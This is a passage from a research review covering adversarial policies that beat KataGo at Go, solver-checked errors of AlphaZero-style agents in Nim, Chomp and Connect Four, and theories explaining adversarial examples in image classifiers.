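A little search stopped the trick. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and it could no longer win at 32. (Modelling KataGo's search exactly raised the rate at 8 visits to 88%, but that advantage had mostly gone by 16.)

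The researchers also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside territory that the opponent can never take. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But passing is the correct choice when two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. The patched program had to play in these positions, and another adversary learned to set them up.

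### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played white and KataGo played black with 1,600 visits:

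- By move 9, the adversary has played so poorly that KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
- At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that seems dead. Elsewhere it plays near the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
- At move 74, it begins to use the "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which by now loop around the small group and join up with themselves.
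- Until move 189, KataGo can save the loop with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might find. It plays elsewhere.
- Move 189 closes the last way out. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss.

In games like this, KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

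| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the cyclic adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the patch | 1,048 | 100 |
| 4,096, with the patch | 1,052 | 95.7 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The cyclic attack took much more compute to train than the passing trick. Wang and colleagues estimated that it used 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. Tseng and colleagues later revised this to 10% because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much compute, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

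David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information about liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone. He thinks that in a loop this information returns to where it started and the network cannot detect this, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. In some positions, changing the colour of one stone breaks the loop without affecting which groups can survive, but KataGo's evaluation still changes sharply. Wang and colleagues also traced the difference to a few signals in the later layers of the network. These tests show that the network treats loops differently, but they don't show that it counts liberties more than once.

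### What more search achieves

KataGo loses less often with more visits, perhaps because it judges loops better. But the adversary's model of KataGo also becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more, and a deeper search might produce fewer loops. To test KataGo's judgment directly, Wang and colleagues took ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, the number used in the original games, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

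The finished adversary sets its traps further ahead than the earlier one did. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's wins against a KataGo with far less search. Even with a billion visits, KataGo failed to find the right move in any of five positions taken from games that the finished adversary had won against one million visits.

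### Amateurs, experts and other programs

A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, yet amateurs beat the adversary, so the researchers had not merely found a more efficient way to train a strong Go player.

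People can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on KGS. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, and a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

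The trained adversary transferred to other Go programs much less well than the cyclic attack it used. Without further training, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted these opponents' moves. A person can adjust to unexpected moves, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

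Two other groups attacked Go programs at about the same time. One of them, Timbers and colleagues, trained an exploiter that won 90% of games against their AlphaZero-style agent when the agent played without search, and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the agent with 800 visits played at a level between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman, so the KataGo results are better evidence about superhuman play.

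Instead of training an opponent, Lan and colleagues added two moves to existing board positions. The added moves hardly changed KataGo's prediction of the winner when it used 800 search visits, but they made it play badly when it used fewer than 50. Wang and colleagues object that the altered game record lists a poor move as KataGo's when KataGo did not choose it. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could win more easily by making it resign.

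### Three repairs and the attacks that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested networks that had trained on cyclic positions, a version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a transformer. The table shows how adversaries did against each, with the unrepaired KataGo for comparison. Where a cell has two numbers, they correspond to the two visit counts in that row. If an adversary's training started from an earlier adversary, the last column includes the compute used for both.

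| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins (%) | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, unrepaired | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65 / 27 | 13 |
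| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75 / 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59 / 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Early version of the original, trained further | 512 / 4,096 | 81 / 4 | 5 |
| Nine rounds | Original, trained further | 512 / 4,096 | 91 / 5 | 9 |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The adversaries again used 600 visits, slightly more than some of the victims had. This extra search does not explain their wins. The three adversaries tested against victims with 512 visits still won between 55% and 91% of games when Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries' search to 64 visits.

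### Seeded positions

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from cyclic positions. He picked these from the adversary's games and added variations by hand, such as the same loop with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of loop.

By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games against the newest large network without search, and none of 400 against the same network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for a further 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor). Its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it still won by using a loop. Its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had become more specialised.

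KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than three times as much of this extra training, and Tseng and colleagues beat it in two ways. One was another loop, almost always with the same shape inside. In the other, a new method called the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The adversary has arranged the game so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, but gives the stones away anyway.

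Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the loop attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. An earlier adversary, trained for only 293 more GPU-days, then beat the May network by building a larger, more elongated loop.

Pelrine also tried these attacks by hand. The gift attack worked for him only against a program without search. At 512 visits, one of the loop attacks took him more than 20 attempts, but the larger loop worked on his third attempt, against the December network with 4,096 visits.

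### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions covered known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to find new ones automatically, using the Go equivalent of adversarial training for images. In each round, the victim trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

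Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, although its win rate rarely reached 100%. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack.

Every adversary in the series used a loop. The loops differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person who knew how to beat one could almost certainly beat them all. The victims had to learn most of these variations separately. The last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 42% of games against the final victim even at 65,536 visits.

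That adversary had trained against the victim in every round, whereas a real attacker might see only the finished program. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone. Both won most of their games when the victim searched with 512 visits, but hardly any at 4,096. The nine rounds seem to have made attacks that work against deep search harder to find, but the last adversary of the series shows that they still exist.

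The repair also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the unrepaired version beat the final repaired version in 66% of games, although both were far stronger than any person.

### A transformer in place of convolutions

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues built a new program with one and trained it only on games it played against itself.

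The program was roughly as strong as the best human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but it had the same weakness. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and 78% at 65,536 visits after more training. Pelrine found it the easiest of the repaired programs to beat with a loop.

The adversary that attacked the transformer used 467% as much compute in total as the victim's own training, partly because the victim had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The further training alone took 409 GPU-days.

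The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer program gave white an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. Because the board is so small, the mistake is less likely to come from the network having too few layers to relate distant stones, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, since training only against itself may do little to make a program explore loops.

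*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that alternates transformer layers with convolutional ones. It was better at recognising loops, but Tseng and colleagues say it is still vulnerable to some positions from the original attack.

### Rules, strength and the cost of an attack

Some people objected that the passing trick wins only on a technicality, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that they switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it lost under the rules it was set to use. Those rules were at least as common in its training as any other set, though they accounted for at most about a fifth of the data. KataGo therefore made a real mistake, but the trick is still weak evidence about superhuman play, because it works only when KataGo does almost no search. The objection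 doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, which captures stones on the board and which Pelrine used to win under ordinary conditions on KGS.

Although KataGo can lose to a prepared expert, it is still superhuman in its average performance against opponents who play to win in the usual way. That estimate comes from a chain of comparisons between programs, which assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. The adversary breaks this assumption. But ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals are direct evidence at the start of the chain, and KataGo's estimated margin at thousands of visits is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. None of the repaired programs meets the stricter standard that Tseng and colleagues propose, under which a program is robust only if no ordinary player could step in at a well-chosen moment and reliably turn a loss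 into a win.

The best argument for the repairs is that they increased the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues roughly projected that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 1,200 for a similar result against the unrepaired program. They thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks on KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

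The later results only partly support this. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train and won 75% of its games against that network. That is about three times the compute of the early version that had won 94% of games against the unrepaired KataGo, while KataGo's own training compute had roughly doubled. But most of the adversary's compute went into earlier adversaries, and someone who already had those needed only the last 293 GPU-days. The compute needed also depends on luck. An adversary can make little progress for hundreds of GPU-days and then suddenly find a strategy that works against deep search, so a stalled attack is weak evidence that a program is safe.

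### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They left out a larger and stronger kind of network that KataGo began using that same month, because it would have required changes to their software. The KataGo project announced two more strong networks on its website in March and April 2026. The network with the highest reliable rating on the site has the same design as the one announced in April.

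These ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. None of these games includes an opponent that deliberately builds loops, so a network could climb the ranking without getting better at defending against that attack. The unrepaired network of 2022 had the highest rating of its time.

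## Mistakes in games whose perfect play is known

Finding an attack on KataGo can take thousands of GPU-days, and a failed search is only weak evidence that no attack exists. In a solved game, testers don't need to search for an attack, because a program called a solver computes the right answer for a position and they can check each move against it. Solvers exist for Connect Four (about 4.5 trillion positions), chess endings with up to seven pieces, and some special Go endings.

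Count a win for the player to move as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value of a position s under perfect play is then:

v(s) = max over moves a of [ −v(position after a) ]

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A move is a mistake if it leads to a worse result than v(s), for example by turning a won position into a drawn one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) measures how much an agent's moves lose on average and how often it spoils a result in whole games against a solver. The paper points out that match ratings show only an agent's strength relative to the opponents it played.

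Some solvers are stricter than others about what counts as a mistake. The Connect Four solver tracks how many moves remain as well as who wins, so it can rank a quick win above a slow one. The solver that Boige and colleagues use for Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, treats all winning moves as equal. An agent that wins more slowly than necessary therefore makes mistakes by the Connect Four solver's standard but not by the Hex solver's.

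### The winning rule in Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from piles. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write the pile sizes in binary and mark each column that contains an odd number of 1s. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
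| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd number of 1s? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, called the nim-sum, is 010, or 2 in decimal. A winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column. The only winning move here is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1, which removes the 1 from the twos column. Fixing that column by changing another pile would mean raising 4 to 6 or 5 to 7, and players cannot add counters.

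If every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd, because it changes only one pile. If some column is odd, the player can always make every column even. The empty table has only even columns, so a player who always leaves every column even takes the last counter.

### Why a network struggles with the rule

A column's parity, meaning whether it is odd or even, depends on every pile. Someone who sees all but one of the piles may have no idea who is winning, whereas someone who sees most of a chess or Go board can usually make a decent guess. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) argues that this makes parity hard to learn from examples, because no part of the position gives a useful hint by itself.

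Self-play gives some training positions the wrong label. AlphaZero-style programs, which search in much the same way as KataGo, label every position in a training game with the game's final result. Early in training both sides play badly, so a player can win from a lost position, and the program then labels that position a win for that player. The network learns from these labels and misdirects the search that produces the next round of training games.

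A network can fail even when all its training labels are correct. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) trained ordinary networks on a million correctly labelled examples to find winning moves in Nim with 20 piles of up to 15 counters. A network that received only the current position was right about 8% of the time. One that also received the previous position was right almost 100% of the time. In these examples the previous nim-sum was always zero, so the change in one pile was enough to work out the new nim-sum. Each result comes from a single training run.

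Riis also proves that one restricted kind of network, with a fixed number of layers and tightly limited weights and thresholds, cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. The proof does not cover ordinary networks, including those in the experiment, or address what training can achieve.

### What happened as the Nim board grew

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Nim with five, six and seven piles. The five-pile board had piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-pile board added a pile of 11, and the seven-pile board added piles of 11 and 13. The move the network rated highest was correct far more often than a random move on five piles, but hardly more often on seven.

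They also tested how often the network could tell whether the player to move was winning:

| Piles | Possible positions | Network's accuracy (%) | Positions that are wins for the player to move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60 | 92.5 |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50 | 93.6 |

The last column, which follows from the nim-sum rule, makes the accuracies hard to interpret. On five piles, a network that always answered "winning" would also score 90%. On seven piles, it would score about 94% on a random sample, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing if the sample was balanced, and much worse than always answering "winning" if it was random. The results on choosing moves are clearer evidence.

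More search did not always help. In one position with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the largest pile. The network assigned a 97% probability to taking eight. After about four million search visits, the winning move had received 0.00021% of them, or roughly nine. On the opening seven-pile board, two of the winning moves received 1.15% and 0.65% of four million visits. An even split among the network's 49 possible moves would have given each about 2%.

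Two further experiments were meant to isolate the cause. Replacing the network with a lookup table on the five-pile board roughly doubled move accuracy, to about 80%, so self-play can find many of the right moves if there is a way to store them. In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own piles, and the network learned to play well within ten rounds of training. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter every time. That game avoids parity, but it is also much easier in every other way, so the result is weak evidence that parity caused the trouble.

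### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

Their example is a Nim board with one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one. The winning first move is to take the whole pile of two. Every later move removes a single counter, so neither player can go wrong, and an agent can become a champion by memorising one move. If some of the single counters are gone but the pile of two remains, the right move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even. An expert has to know this, but a champion who moves first never faces that position.

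In practice, Zhou and Riis judge whether an agent is a champion by its rating against earlier versions of itself, which is a much easier test than their definition. The seven-pile agent's rating rose for a while and then stalled, although its moves were close to random when judged against perfect play. By their definition, even KataGo is not a champion, because the cyclic attack defeats it from the normal starting position.

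### Chomp and Connect Four

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) reports a similar test on Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp begins with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing the whole block from there to the bottom right corner, and whoever takes the top left square loses. The first player can always win, but no one knows a general rule for how.

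Square boards are an exception. The first player can take the square diagonally next to the top left one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the standard agent played exactly this way, but it did much worse on slightly rectangular boards.

The table compares standard AlphaZero training with a version that also learned from a solver. For each game and method, Kong and colleagues trained three agents and checked 60 games the agents played against themselves. They also tested the agents on 34 to 56 positions reached by random moves. The Chomp figures count only positions with a winning move, because no move is better than another in a lost position.

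| | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that match perfect play, standard (%) | 60.9 | 47.4 | 78.5 |
| Moves that match perfect play, with solver (%) | 94.8 | 100 | 84.9 |
| Flawless games out of 60, standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawless games out of 60, with solver | 34 | 60 | 0 |
| Matches in random positions, standard (%) | 50.0 | 40.0 | 58.9 |
| Matches in random positions, with solver (%) | 100 | 82.9 | 76.8 |

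In Chomp, the standard agents got the first move wrong in all 120 games. In Connect Four, their first mistake came around the second move on average.

Opponents failed to exploit many of these mistakes. In 117 of 814 lost positions in Connect Four, the player to move went on to win because the other side also made a mistake. Results like these would give the network wrong labels in training.

Kong and colleagues also tried Riis's idea of showing the network earlier positions. In Chomp, this lowered the network's agreement with perfect play to 48.3% and 46.3%. They suggest that seeing earlier positions helps in Nim because a move changes a single number, whereas a move in Chomp removes a two-dimensional block.

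### What the solver repaired

The version with a solver adds one term to the usual training loss:

total loss = move loss + result loss + λ × solver loss

The first two terms train the network to predict the moves its search chose and the winner of the game. The third is small when the network gives most of its probability to the solver's best moves, and λ sets the weight of this term. The games and the search do not use the solver.

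On the larger Chomp board, this removed every mistake from the 60 games, but the agents still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. They had learned to play well in the positions that good play leads to, but not reliably in others. Sixty games of self-play are also too few to show that the agents would beat every opponent. On the smaller board, they made no mistakes in 34 random positions but made some in 26 of the 60 games.

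In Connect Four, the solver delayed the first mistake until about the sixth move, but every game still contained one. The share of lost positions that ended in a win rose from 14% to 17%, so the extra training did not make misleading results less common. The method also needs a program that already plays perfectly, and nobody has one for full games of chess or Go.

### Larger agents and more familiar games

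These agents had little training, so better training might remove many of their mistakes. Kong and colleagues used 7,000 games per run for Chomp and 14,000 per run for Connect Four, and Zhou and Riis used small networks with only 50 to 100 visits per move in training.

Boige and colleagues found some support for this in Connect Four and Hex on a 7-by-7 board. AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning became more accurate when it searched more during training. A simpler method that looks only one move ahead learned even more accurate estimates. It labels a position with the best value among the positions that can follow, instead of the game's final result, so a blunder much later in the game does not directly distort the label. In Connect Four, its agent was slightly weaker than an AlphaZero agent with 512 visits, but in Hex it was stronger. Part of the problem may therefore be how AlphaZero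 learns.

Much stronger programs also fall short of perfect play. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested a strong KataGo network on 22 difficult Go endings in which White can win by half a point. These endings divide into small separate areas that a solver can analyse exactly. With 100 visits, KataGo chose a winning move 73.6% of the time. It scored 98.3% on 126 mostly easier positions.

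Increasing the search to 102,400 visits did not steadily improve KataGo's play. In one ending, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits and then switched to a losing one. These results show that a superhuman program can misjudge a position, but because the positions are composed puzzles, they do not show how often it does so in ordinary games.

Chess programs do better by this test. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested two leading programs on endings with three to five pieces, and counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. Without search, the programs made mistakes in about 1% to 2% of positions. In the four sets of endings that the paper retested, a search of up to 400 positions removed most of those mistakes.

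In Nim and Chomp, unlike most games, both players always have the same moves available, and a hidden mathematical rule often decides the winner. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), a statement from Riis's university, Queen Mary University of London, adds that the Nim results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go. The parity explanation may well apply only to a narrow class of games. It cannot explain the mistakes in Connect Four, which has no such rule, or in the Go endings.

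### Mistakes that an opponent can use

The 78.5% agreement in Connect Four understates how well the agents play, because the strict solver counts a slower win as a mistake. In Chomp, every counted mistake turns a winning position into a losing one, but the opponent still has to find the right reply. A mistake in a position that the agent never reaches doesn't affect its results unless someone can steer the game there.

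The count can also make an agent look safer than it is. Husna and Müller had KataGo play won endings against their solver, and KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games in their main set. The solver plays perfectly, but when it is losing it does not favor the moves that KataGo handles worst. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, had learned to steer games into positions that KataGo misjudges.

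## Explanations for failures that recur across domains

Researchers mostly look to training to explain the failures that recur across image classifiers, malware detectors and Go programs, because these systems have little else in common. One explanation is that models rely on patterns that people cannot see. Others are that robustness takes more data or larger networks than accuracy does, that robustness and accuracy can conflict, and that training doesn't cover some of the inputs a system later receives.

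### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument leaves open why training produces such vulnerable weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those weights detect something useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature can be useful in two ways:

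useful: E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

The second condition requires the feature to agree with the label on average even after an attacker makes the most damaging change δ within the budget. The shape of a dog's ears might meet both conditions, while a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might meet only the first, because a tiny change can reverse it. Ordinary training uses both kinds of feature without distinguishing between them.

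To test this, the researchers chose a new class for each training image in CIFAR-10, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

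| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| New class chosen at random for each image | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Same new class for every image of a given class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The most surprising result is the network's 43.7% accuracy in the bottom row. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If every dog in the training set is labeled "horse", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs horses and score close to zero. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

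The middle row is weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on the same altered images using only ten robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% when the new classes were random, so the alterations had also added traces of robust features. It scored 6.8% when the new classes were fixed, which is worse than guessing, so these traces cannot explain the bottom row.

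Hidden features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with fixed new classes. The designs that learned the most from these images were also misled most often by attacks made for the original network.

It is less clear what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the features help mainly with the kind of training that produced them. The researchers built one set of images from an ordinary network's features and another from a robust network's. On a small version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels on the ordinary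 network's set kept 65% of the accuracy it would get from normal images. A network that learned without labels, by matching different views of the same image, kept only 7% with that set, but 78% with the robust network's set. The hidden features therefore look more like shortcuts for labelling than general facts about what the images show.

### Attacks that use no such pattern

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that hidden features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. It introduced an attack that searches for an image that one network misclassifies but ten others, trained identically from different random starts, still classify correctly. These images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made with ordinary PGD. A network trained on these images with fixed new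 labels scored 2.5% on normal photographs, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed hidden features caused every adversarial example.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind is. They repeated the relabelling experiment, with scores of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10, and then trained four more copies of an attacked network. They counted an alteration as a quirk of the attacked network if it barely changed the copies' combined output. Quirks made up 64% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The method treats transfer as a sign of a shared feature, which is plausible but indirect.

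The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. One training method favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It raised accuracy under the 1/255 attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and sharply reduced the share of quirks, but accuracy under the 8/255 attack stayed below 1%.

### How much data robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of d numbers, and the two classes form round clouds centred on the points θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, while the noise in each has a typical size of up to a constant times d^¼. When d is large, no single coordinate is therefore much use for telling the classes apart, but all the coordinates together separate them well.

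In this problem, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error. Now let an attacker change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is a constant no larger than ¼. The number of examples n needed for the same error under attack is then:

enough: n ≥ c₁ · ε² · √d

too few for any method: n ≤ c₂ · ε² · √d / log d

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. With too few examples, the error under attack is close to one half. The second result holds for every learning method and every kind of model.

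The reason is close to the linear argument. The simplest classifier uses the average of its training examples as weights, with examples from the second class negated. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, which largely cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push each coordinate in the direction that its weight makes most damaging. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the attack stops working once n is around ε²√d.

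The theorem proves that robustness can need far more data than accuracy, but not that this is true for photographs. In a second problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value before classifying undoes any small change, and one example is then enough for both accuracy and robustness. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits resemble this case, which may be why robust accuracy on them is so much higher than on CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, also reports that the extra data required depends on the distribution.

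Some evidence from real images supports this. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified nearly all the attacked CIFAR-10 images in its training set but only 47% of those in the test set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the role of dataset size. The best counter-evidence is a formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 networks, in which adding images does not reduce most of the remaining loss.

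### How many parameters robustness needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit that depends on the size of the model. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples of d numbers each, the theorem gives, apart from logarithmic factors:

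Lipschitz constant ≥ C · √( nd / p )

Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it with a small Lipschitz constant takes roughly nd. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. High-dimensional bell curves have this property.
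- The labels contain some randomness, and the model fits the training data more closely than that randomness should allow. The constant C depends on how much more closely.

The proof is a counting argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant L has a chance of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of fitting n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L², which means L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

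Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Because the images vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150. This gives a requirement of about one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. The same reasoning gives a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative.

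The theorem sets a minimum size, but a model above it may still not be robust. It concerns the fit to the training data, not accuracy on new images under attack, and it measures changes by Euclidean size. It also does not apply if training stops before the model fits the randomness in the labels. In Nakkiran's example, each image is all black or all white, and 10% are mislabelled. A network trained until it fitted the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01, although a robust classifier could withstand changes of 0.9. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

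The isoperimetry assumption matters too. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker limit √(n/p) for arbitrary data, so about n parameters might be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) tries to connect the law to accuracy under attack on new data, and describes recent work that extends the law from squared error to the losses classifiers normally use.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

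Even unlimited data and parameters may not be enough to make a classifier robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise of typical size 1, where η is small.

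With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 is 0.03y with noise of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 turns that average into −0.03y, and the classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The same attacker cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

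A compromise between the two does badly. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary examples, and on nearly all of these the weak features are right. A classifier with 1% error can therefore follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of such disagreements. Under attack, the weak features point the wrong way, so about 95% of examples are disagreements in which only the reliable feature is right. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those, or 19% of all examples. In general, for a classifier with ordinary error rate e:

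robust accuracy ≤ 0.95 / 0.05 × e = 19e

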